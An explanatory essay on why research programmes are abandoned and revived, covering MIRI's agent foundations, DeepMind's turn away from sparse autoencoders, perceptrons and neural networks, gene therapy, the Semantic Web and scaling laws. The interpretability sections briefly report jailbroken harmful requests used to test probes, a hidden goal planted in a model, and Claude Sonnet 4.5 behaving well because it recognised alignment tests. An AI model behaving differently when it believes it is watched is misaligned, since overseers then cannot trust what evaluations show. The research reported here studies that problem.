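Companies kept using rule-based programs where the programs saved enough money. In 1993 AT&T was using one called PROSE to configure telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast as DEC's computers. Wright and colleagues, who built it, kept the product knowledge in a separate file, written in a language they had limited so that the computer could detect many contradictions. Product specialists could read it with a little help. Before PROSE, getting a correct specification to the factory generally took 7 to 14 days. With PROSE, an employee could send one as soon as the order was complete.

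Other companies absorbed the methods into ordinary software. Senator notes that Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products, which suited customers whose transactions were already in a database. Banks and insurers bought business-rule software to apply their own policies on loans and claims. A bank has already written down its lending policy, so nobody has to extract it from a specialist by correcting one mistake after another. In 2009, IBM bought ILOG, a French company that sold such software. By then, few of ILOG's customers would have called the software AI.

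## Two alignment research programmes that their own teams cut back

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. In two recent cases, people who had worked on an alignment programme decided to cut it back and published their reasons. By contrast, customers ended the market for expert systems, and funders ended American research on machine translation.

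### Agent foundations at MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, in 2000. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because it assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In 2013 it made agent foundations its main programme.

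Agent foundations is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of idealised agents, where an agent is anything that forms beliefs and chooses actions to reach a goal. Standard theories of rational choice assume that an agent has unlimited time to think, stands outside the world it reasons about and never changes itself, none of which would be true of a real AI. MIRI's researchers doubted that people could reliably direct such a system towards a goal if they couldn't describe how it should reason even in an ideal case.

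They did solve one problem about uncertainty in mathematics. In ordinary probability theory, an agent has to give every provable statement a probability of 1, even if finding the proof would take a million years, so the theory gives no guidance on what to believe about a distant digit of pi that nobody has computed. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published a solution called logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices are acceptable if no trader with a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

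Suppose the market charges 20 cents for a share in "this digit is a 7" on each of many distant digits. A trader who sells one share per digit pays out $1 about one time in ten, gaining 10 cents a share on average. To stop this, the price has to move towards 10 cents, which matches the sensible probability of 10% if no fast program can find a pattern in the digits. Garrabrant's team proved that a single algorithm can set prices that no such trader can keep profiting from. The algorithm is much too slow to use, but the proof showed that the standard could be met.

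The problem of "tiling agents" is still open. An AI that can rewrite its own program should do so only if it can trust the new version, which may be too intelligent for it to predict in detail. If it trusts only proofs, it has to prove that everything the new version can prove is true. But a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent system of proof can't prove this about itself in general. The AI could fully trust only a successor with a weaker system of proof, and the next successor would need a weaker system still. Researchers have found ways around this in special cases. Demski (2024) writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the same theory might also help people decide when they can trust an AI.

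In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a second programme, which looked for a way to build AI without gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of connections by which neural networks learn. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that this project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame the team's own mistakes, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. MIRI stopped partly because the work was too slow, as Soares thought alignment researchers had to finish before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities.

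This admission did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI had continued on a smaller scale. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of abstract theory about agents as its most interesting public work of the year.

By January 2024 MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. GPT-4 had been more capable than some of its staff expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023 most of its researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, with a median estimate of nine years away. MIRI thought alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI down. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed, writing in a note to the organisation's update that it was better placed to contribute through research than through campaigning.

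MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team and done this kind of research themselves, no longer expected it to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI praised the team's work and said it had considered keeping the team as a separately funded group. Abram Demski, one of its members, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He still planned to continue with tiling agents and asked readers for donations, and Garrabrant and others also meant to carry on as independent researchers.

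The deadline is the best-documented cause. MIRI's leaders might have accepted the same rate of progress if they had expected to have fifty years. MIRI never claimed that anyone had shown the problems to be insoluble, and no rival theory had overtaken agent foundations. Difficulty also mattered, because Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt alignment until they had enhanced their own intelligence. Their alternative was a political campaign, which MIRI considered very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than its other options.

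Lack of money doesn't seem to have been a cause. In 2020 MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million, had received about $6.4 million from donors that year, and saw no need for a winter fundraiser. It also gave no financial reason for its 2024 decision. But money immediately became a problem for the researchers who left. Demski had been out of work for over a month when he wrote his post and had not yet found a grant.

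MIRI's slow progress is weak evidence about how hard the subject is. A reader of the 2024 update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. MIRI also kept most of its later research secret, and Demski thinks this slowed the work considerably by cutting researchers off from criticism.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The second case had much quicker feedback. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, each list has 3,584 numbers. Reading them one at a time doesn't help much, because a single number may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model uses more concepts than the list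 has numbers, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many numbers, and these patterns overlap. The overlap causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are relevant at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate the patterns. It converts a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of "features" *f*, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them:

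f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to make this sum as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second is a penalty for every active feature. Together they train the network to represent each list accurately with only a few features. Researchers don't specify which concepts the network should find, and they label a feature after training by looking at the texts that activate it most.

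In October 2023 the AI company Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to split 512 units of a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew and legal language. In May 2024 it extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. When its researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began claiming to be the bridge. OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made scaling up the method one of its two main goals.

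These results showed that many features were readable and that some affected what a model wrote, but not that sparse autoencoders were better than other tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists several practical successes, such as removing a bias from a classifier, but points out that each study looked at a single example and that comparisons with other methods varied in rigour.

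### Google DeepMind's test

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., March 2025), the DeepMind team tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some requests with jailbreaks, pieces of text that get a model to ignore its restrictions. They also wrote harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

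The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The team trained its probes on 4,046 requests and checked them on 1,014 similar ones. The main test used another 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that the probes had not seen. The team expected a probe that used only a few readable features to do well on this test, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

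Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe with only one sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 could, and it also handled similar requests, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. In the table, a score of 1 means the probe always rates a harmful request above a harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

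| | Training requests | Similar requests | Unfamiliar requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of the linear probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with rebuilt activations | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss after further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The sparse autoencoder had therefore thrown away some information about harmful intent, and this mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests.

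The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders, because the team had used one to find a flaw in an early version of its data, where only the harmless examples contained questions, and fixing that flaw also helped the linear probe. Harmful intent may also be too vague a concept to correspond to a few features, in which case even a perfect sparse autoencoder could have failed the test. Smith and colleagues accepted that the result alone would not have justified a change of direction. They also relied on studies by other groups, in which sparse autoencoders had done badly at detecting other concepts, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour.

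In the study on detecting concepts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simple methods across many datasets. Two of the five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind report, so the two results are not fully independent. But bias against the method is an unlikely explanation, because *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that the researchers had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, and that promising early results kept disappearing once they compared the method with a strong alternative. Anthropic, however, had found that sparse autoencoders were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology.

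DeepMind's team stopped most of its basic research on sparse autoencoders, but kept them as a tool. It suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

### The pragmatic turn and the replies

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the Google DeepMind team dropped the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It proposed to judge its work by "proxy tasks", measurable problems on current models that resemble the ones it expects to matter later. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations without knowing how accurate they needed to be.

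Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not misbehaved in Anthropic's alignment tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted that difference from the model's activations during the tests. The rate of misbehaviour then rose to about 8%. The method required no sparse autoencoder and only a rough understanding of the model.

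Nanda (2025) writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but are good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. For example, the DeepMind team credits them and closely related methods with revealing that models plan ahead, and with helping to uncover a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. The team adds that the people looking for this goal could search the documents used to train it into the model, and that such documents might not be available in a real case.

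An interpretability researcher at OpenAI replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), stressing that this was a personal view. The post argues that a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning on a new kind of AI, so full understanding could be worth a long effort. It also points to recent progress. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most connection weights are zero, which let them explain some simple behaviours with about half a dozen parts. A well-known 2022 explanation of a similar behaviour needed more than two dozen much larger parts.

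But those were new models built to be readable, and the DeepMind team doubts that anyone will make the technique efficient enough for the most capable ones. The OpenAI researcher also concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available measures of understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the new standard itself. It argues that if researchers have to beat simple methods on a practical task, the work that survives will be whatever passes that test, whether or not it explains anything.

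Many people kept working on sparse autoencoders. DeepMind released a new collection of them, Gemma Scope 2, later in December 2025. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), an October survey, cites work from that year on using them to stop irrelevant documents from misleading a model. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) cites a study in which sparse autoencoder features detected toxic text better than ordinary activations did, partly because they transferred better to new data, which they had failed to do in DeepMind's test.

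*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the method's value as still debated. In its experiments, ordinary sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations well, but their features matched a list of known concepts less closely than the features of autoencoders given those concepts during training. This was expected, but it confirms that accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee the right features. Researchers hadn't settled on a better measure either, judging by two other 2026 papers, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*.

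DeepMind's team cut back mainly because it had a better alternative. Linear probes took less compute and worked better on its chosen task. The remaining problems also looked hard, since larger sparse autoencoders still left errors that showed no sign of going away. A deadline mattered less than at MIRI. The team wanted results within about ten years and thought AGI possible in two to five, but said it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. It denied that it had to prove its usefulness to Google. Outsiders can't check this, but there is no evidence of a budget cut.

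### What two self-reported cases can support

Both teams had a reason to present their decisions as sensible, and both were trying to persuade others, MIRI to halt AI development and DeepMind to adopt its approach. Their admissions of failure are fairly credible because they had spent years on the work, but their explanations deserve less trust. This is especially true of MIRI, which published very little of what had failed, while DeepMind described its test in enough detail for others to challenge it.

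The cases are also too similar to count as independent samples, because both groups belong to a small community that expects AGI fairly soon. A deadline may matter much less to researchers in other subjects. Some researchers continued to work in each area. Agent foundations lost its main institutional home, which comes close to abandonment, whereas one influential team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

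The two cases show that a team can leave a line of research that still has funding and that nobody has refuted, which is what Laudan meant by a decision to stop pursuing a theory. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because most teams that lose hope in a project don't publish an account of it.

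## How abandoned programmes survive and return

Most researchers gave up on neural networks in the late 1960s and, after a revival, again in the late 1990s. Both times a few groups carried on, mostly outside the main centres of AI research. Neural networks have been the basis of nearly all AI since 2012, so their recovery is the most complete of any abandoned programme in the field's history.

### What a perceptron computes

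Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which he announced in 1958, decides whether a set of inputs belongs to a class. In the simplest version, each input is 1 or 0, and the perceptron multiplies it by a number called a weight. It adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

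A perceptron learns from examples. If it outputs 0 when the answer is 1, the training rule raises the weights of the inputs that were on, and after the opposite mistake it lowers them. If some set of weights gets all the examples right, this rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

For some tasks no such weights exist. The best-known example is "exclusive or" (XOR), where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. We write w₁ and w₂ for the weights and θ for the threshold.

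| Input 1 | Input 2 | Total | Correct output | Condition on the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | w₁ | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | w₂ | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | w₁ + w₂ | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

The two middle rows imply that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2θ. The first row implies that θ is at least zero, so 2θ is at least θ. The total in the last row is therefore above the threshold, and the perceptron outputs 1 when it should output 0.

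One extra "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. In an example from Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output's total. If the input weights are 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, one active input gives a total of 1, so the output is 1. Two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output is 0. Researchers knew about such solutions by the early 1960s, but they had to choose the weights by hand. When a network with hidden units made a mistake, nobody had a good way to work out which weights had caused it.

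### What Minsky and Papert proved

Rosenblatt's actual machines had a middle layer of "association units" with fixed wiring, each connected to part of the picture. Only the weights after this layer could change. Such a machine could compute XOR, because an association unit connected to both inputs can do the job of a hidden unit. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert therefore asked the harder question of how much of the picture a single association unit must receive input from.

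Minsky and Papert proved that to compute parity, which is whether the number of active pixels is odd or even, at least one unit must take input from every pixel. (XOR is parity with two pixels.) Each unit in Rosenblatt's Mark I could take input from at most 40 of its 400 pixels. To compute connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece, the number of pixels a unit must take input from grows without limit as the picture gets larger. On a 100 by 100 grid, it is many hundreds.

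Their simplest proof about connectedness works much like the XOR table. They drew four long shapes that differed only at the left and right ends, and assumed that no unit received input from both ends. The first shape is in two pieces. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the shape in two pieces. For a perceptron to classify the first three shapes correctly, each change must push its total above the threshold. The two changes together push the total higher still, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth shape as connected.

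Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program could do both tasks easily. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's at Cornell University, replied in a 1970 review that people can't do them at a glance either, and asked whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph was even or odd. This was a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but not as a useful machine.

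None of Minsky and Papert's theorems covered networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension" to such networks "is sterile", and added that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem.

### How the refutation grew in the retelling

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved in early neural network research for his thesis, and found that two of the three main American groups had left the field before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. Accounts of AI's history often say that the book ended the research, and as recently as 2025, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen wrote that it had argued that neural networks would never be useful for real-world tasks. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford moved to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems in the mid-1960s. Charles Rosen's group at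 the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network machine, Minos, in 1966. The group hired one of Minsky's students to teach it Lisp, and started work on the robot Shakey. Rosen said the most critical problem had been that his group never managed to train more than one layer automatically.

Rosenblatt carried on at Cornell, working on a perceptron called Tobermory that was meant to detect a mouse running across a room and report it aloud. His main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, gave grants of around $40,000 to $50,000, and he never persuaded ARPA to provide the much larger sums it gave to symbolic AI. He died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

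Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people came to read Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* as a proof against neural networks in general because symbolic AI was becoming established and needed legitimacy. When neural networks returned in the 1980s, people rewrote the history again. For example, in 1981 Minsky told an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons until the book "put a stop to those", but by 1988 Papert was complaining that AI had appropriated the book as a proof that neural networks were universally bad. His essay that year, *One AI or Many*, told the story as a fairy tale in which a jealous sister, symbolic AI, wants Lord DARPA's money and sends Minsky and Papert to kill the other sister.

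Olazaran's evidence on dates is strong, but his thesis goes too far in claiming that nothing about the case against perceptrons was compelling in itself. The theorems were correct, and nobody could yet train a network with several layers. Rosen's group had run into this training problem in its own laboratory years before Minsky and Papert published anything about it. The retelling is a better explanation of why so few people took up neural networks in the 1970s than of why the earlier groups had left.

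### Other names and other departments

In the 1970s, most neural network researchers worked in psychology, neuroscience and engineering, and a larger share than before were in Europe and Japan. Some studied how a network could recall a whole memory from part of it. Others modelled how growing nerve fibres form orderly maps in the brain. These were respectable questions in those fields, so researchers could publish answers without promising to build an intelligent machine.

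Engineering schools also had a separate pattern-recognition community, according to the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, whose work is described in Communications of the ACM. It worked on its own problems and did not need the approval of the leading AI laboratories. Meanwhile, computer scientists forgot neural networks so thoroughly that in 1994 the head of Manchester University's AI group listed them as the most recent of the field's few successes.

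Widrow spent these years applying his training methods to signal processing. In 1986 he heard about a conference on neural networks in Snowbird, Utah, and went. A speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963. Nobody in the room knew what he looked like, so he raised his hand and introduced himself.

### Back-propagation and the first return

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made training several layers practical in their 1986 paper on back-propagation. They replaced the perceptron's abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a slight change in any weight changes the output slightly. The network processes an example, compares its output with the right answer and then calculates an error signal δ for each unit, starting at the output and working backwards. For a hidden unit *j* the signal is

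δⱼ = sⱼ × (wⱼ₁δ₁ + wⱼ₂δ₂ + …)

where δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the signals of the units that *j* feeds into, each *w* is the weight of the connection to that unit, and sⱼ is the slope of the curve at unit *j*. A hidden unit therefore gets more of the blame if it has strong connections to units that were badly wrong. The weight from unit *i* to unit *j* then changes by −ηxᵢδⱼ, where xᵢ is the output of unit *i* and η is a small step size. Paul Werbos had described the method in his Harvard thesis in 1974, but hardly anyone noticed.

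Back-propagation was slow. One small network learned XOR after 2,232 presentations of the four examples, and another learned parity for four inputs after 45,200. In the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert asked whether this was good or bad, and warned that methods that improve by small steps tend to do much worse on larger problems. But computers had improved enough to make slow learning tolerable. Minsky told Olazaran that "efficient" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, and that a million was no longer so bad.

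In the most famous early application, NETtalk, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg taught a network to pronounce English text. After about 12 hours of computing, it was 95% accurate on the 1,024 words of its training text and 78% accurate on new text from the same speaker. A commercial product based on hand-written rules did better, but those rules had taken years to write. Olazaran cites an estimate that the number of neural network researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Work cites another historian's finding that ten times as many publications appeared in 1990 as in 1980.

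Widrow directed a DARPA study of neural networks in the winter of 1987–88. It led to a proposal for an eight-year programme costing $390 million, and its sponsor within the agency called the technology more important than the atom bomb. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, part of it for comparing neural networks with rival methods, including symbolic AI. The agency's deputy director of research called it a gamble on the belief that large networks would do well on large problems, and admitted that no theory supported this. The belief turned out to be right, but showing this convincingly took another 24 years.

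### The second decline and ImageNet

In the 1990s, many machine learning researchers turned from neural networks to newer methods such as support vector machines. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022) attributes this shift to the newer methods' greater theoretical rigour. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Its training always reaches the best solution, while training a neural network can reach a different one each time. By 2000, the organisers of NeurIPS, then called NIPS, had noticed that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

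Networks with many layers had a further problem. The slope sⱼ of the usual curve is never more than 0.25, so an error signal passing back through eight layers can shrink by a factor of 65,000 unless the weights are large. The first layers then learn almost nothing.

Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). In 2004 CIFAR started a small programme under his direction that brought together people who still worked on neural networks, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The money was modest, but the researchers needed colleagues more than equipment. In 2006 Hinton and two co-authors showed that they could train a deep network by first training it one layer at a time. This method later proved unnecessary for many tasks, but it persuaded more people to try deep networks again.

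The missing computing power came from graphics chips made for video games. These chips do the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once, and a neural network also consists mostly of multiplications and additions that a chip can do in parallel. In 2006, Nvidia announced CUDA, which let programmers use its graphics chips for other work. Many people were sceptical at the time, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The article also stresses how much the breakthrough owed to new data from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that people had labelled by hand.

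In the annual ImageNet competition, a program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each image belonged to. The error rate was the share of images for which all five guesses were wrong.

| Year | Entry | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | Winner | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Best entry other than AlexNet | 26.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (winner) | 15.3% |
| 2015 | Winner, a much deeper neural network | 3.6% |

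AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, and took six days to train on two graphics chips. Its basic design was close to that of LeCun's digit readers, which were also convolutional networks that looked for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. The version LeCun published in 1998 had about 60,000 adjustable numbers. AlexNet also replaced the old curve with ReLU, whose slope is 1 for any positive input, so its error signals shrank much less. The 15.3% error rate came from averaging several networks, but a single one would still have won easily.

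### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. The computers of the 1970s and 1980s were good at following instructions one after another, which suited symbolic AI. Neural networks need many small calculations, which those computers had to do mostly one at a time.

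The history of the 1960s supports her argument. Early neural network machines stored their weights in analogue hardware, as continuous electrical quantities, and Olazaran notes that analogue computing lost out to digital just as the first neural network groups were giving up. Graphics chips later greatly reduced the number of machines needed. In 2012 Google trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines, and the next year a Stanford group trained one the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

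Luck in hardware can also help one programme while harming another. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* points out that cheap workstations ruined the makers of Lisp machines but helped neural network researchers.

Hardware is only part of the explanation. Faster chips would have been little use in 1970 without a way of training several layers, or in 2000 without millions of labelled images. Support vector machines could also run on graphics chips, but they gained less from very large data sets. The hardware explanation is also hard to test, because nobody knows how well the losing approaches would have done on hardware designed for them. It is most useful as a warning to funders that a method's poor results may be partly due to the machine it runs on. The chip industry now designs its most expensive products for neural networks, so a rival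 approach would probably start at a greater disadvantage than neural networks did.

### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy also lacked one crucial component, a safe way to get a working gene into a patient's cells. Researchers usually put the gene into a virus after removing the virus's harmful parts. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disease, joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The virus provoked a massive immune reaction, and he died four days after the injection. Regulators found that the researchers had broken the trial's rules and had not promptly reported earlier side effects. James Wilson, who ran the university's gene therapy institute, had a financial stake in a company that stood to benefit.

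Gene therapy suffered a second setback soon afterwards. Doctors in Paris and London had used it to treat 20 boys born without a working immune system, and most of them recovered well. But the virus that carried the new gene had inserted it next to genes that control cell growth. Five of the boys developed leukaemia, and one died. Companies and investors largely left the field, while public agencies, university hospitals and patients' charities in France and Italy kept some of the work going.

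For the liver, eye and nerves, many researchers then switched to adeno-associated virus, which usually provokes a milder immune reaction. Wilson's own laboratory discovered several of the virus's most useful variants. For blood cells, researchers designed viruses that were less likely to switch on neighbouring genes. European regulators approved a first treatment in 2012, and American regulators approved Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness, in 2017. Zolgensma followed in 2019 for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that kills most babies with the severe form before the age of two if untreated.

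Selling gene therapies has been harder than proving that they work. A company with a one-off treatment for a rare disease soon runs out of existing patients, and it isn't paid every year as the maker of a daily pill is. It therefore charges millions of dollars per patient, and insurers hesitate. The first gene therapy approved in Europe had only one commercial customer before its owner withdrew it. In February 2025 Pfizer gave up its haemophilia treatment Beqvez, less than a year after American approval, because patients and doctors had shown little interest. Bluebird bio, once worth over $10 billion, had three approved gene therapies when private investors bought it that year for less than $100 million.

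Gene therapy still has safety problems. In 2025 two boys died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, a treatment for muscular dystrophy, and regulators restricted its use. But in the same year doctors in Philadelphia, the city where Gelsinger died, treated a baby who had a disease closely related to Gelsinger's. They used a gene-editing drug that they had designed for him alone, and delivered it in tiny droplets of fat instead of a virus. Gene therapy has returned as a science, but it may lose much of its commercial funding for a second time.

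### The Semantic Web

The Semantic Web lost attention and has not made a comparable return. Its founders wanted web pages labelled with simple statements such as "Dr Lee – works at – Park Clinic", in shared vocabularies, so that programs could combine statements from different sites. In the article that launched the idea, software agents arrange a course of physiotherapy by comparing clinics, insurance and the family's free time.

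Before interest faded around 2010, the programme produced standards for writing the statements (RDF), defining vocabularies (OWL) and querying them (SPARQL). It had less success getting people to use these standards. A clinic had to pay someone upfront to label its pages, but would benefit only if enough other sites did the same and somebody built good agents.

Search companies solved this problem for a smaller version of the idea. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo introduced Schema.org, a common set of labels for things such as recipes, prices and opening hours. Website owners had a reason to use the labels because they could make a page more prominent in search results. In 2012 Google launched its Knowledge Graph, a large database of linked facts. Neither required much of the logical reasoning that the founders had wanted. Today's software agents mostly use language models to read pages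 written for people, so a rival programme is now pursuing the original goal.

### What the cases have in common

American machine translation lost its funding after the ALPAC report of 1966. IBM revived it in the late 1980s by applying the statistical methods it had developed for speech recognition, according to Communications of the ACM.

| Programme | What was missing | What changed | Who paid meanwhile | Years |
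| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural networks, first return | A way to train several layers | Back-propagation and cheaper computers | Universities, mostly outside AI | 17 (1969–1986) |
| Neural networks, second return | Data and computing power | ImageNet and graphics chips | CIFAR, universities and some companies | About 15 (late 1990s–2012) |
| Machine translation in the US | Digital text and computing power | Statistical methods | Siemens, then IBM | About 20 (1966–late 1980s) |
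| Gene therapy | Safe delivery | Better viruses | Public agencies, hospitals and charities | 18 (1999–2017) |
| Semantic Web | A reason to label pages | Search engines rewarded labels | Universities and search companies | No return as a programme |

How long a programme took to return depends on the dates chosen. Neural networks could be said to have taken 43 years if the revival of the 1980s is ignored. In most of these cases, the missing component came at least partly from people working on something else, such as video games or speech recognition. The researchers who had stayed with the programme were ready to use the component, but they could not have planned when it would arrive.

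A funder can't use the table to estimate how likely an abandoned programme is to return. People write histories of neural networks because neural networks succeeded, but nobody has written the history of most programmes that never returned. To estimate the odds, someone would have to list the programmes that funders and researchers abandoned in, say, the 1970s, without knowing what became of them, and then count how many returned. The column on what was missing also depends on hindsight, because a missing component is easy to name once somebody has supplied it.

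Artificial life would not normally appear in such a table. Its researchers built simulated creatures that copied themselves, mutated and competed for computer time, hoping to find principles that applied to both living things and machines. Interest grew quickly in the early 1990s, and in 1996 the philosopher Andy Clark presented artificial life in a textbook as one of three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic AI and neural networks. It soon faded as a general science of life, although biologists still use some of its methods. A reader of Clark's textbook would have had little reason to expect that, of the three, neural networks would take over AI.

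## Whether further AI progress is getting harder

Neural network research has kept its funding since 2012, and the networks were still improving quickly on most tests at the end of 2026. But AI companies have had to multiply the computing power they use almost every year to keep up that pace, and they can't do so forever. How much progress slows when they stop depends on how much of the past progress came from computing power and how much research AI systems can do themselves.

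### Scaling laws

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error falls smoothly as its developers spend more computing power, or "compute", on training it. Error here means how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. A DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann refined the result in 2022. If developers divide their compute sensibly between a larger model and more text, the team's figures imply roughly

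L = E + kC^(−0.154)

*L* is the error, *C* is the compute, and *k* sets the scale. *E* is the part of the error that no model can avoid, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the remaining avoidable error.

| Compute | Avoidable error left |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 24% |

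The first tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the original avoidable error, and the fourth removes about 10%. Halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute. By this measure, progress on language models was already getting harder before ChatGPT was released.

But users don't care about this error directly, and a small fall in it can make a model much more likely to complete a long task. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and any mistake ruins the result. It completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it makes a mistake on 0.5% of steps instead, it succeeds 61% of the time. As with transistors, whether returns are diminishing depends on the unit used to measure progress.

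### Capability scores and time horizons

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many AI tests into one score. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the speed-up to April 2024, with the best score rising by about 8 points a year before then and 15 after.

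METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizons in the table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon |
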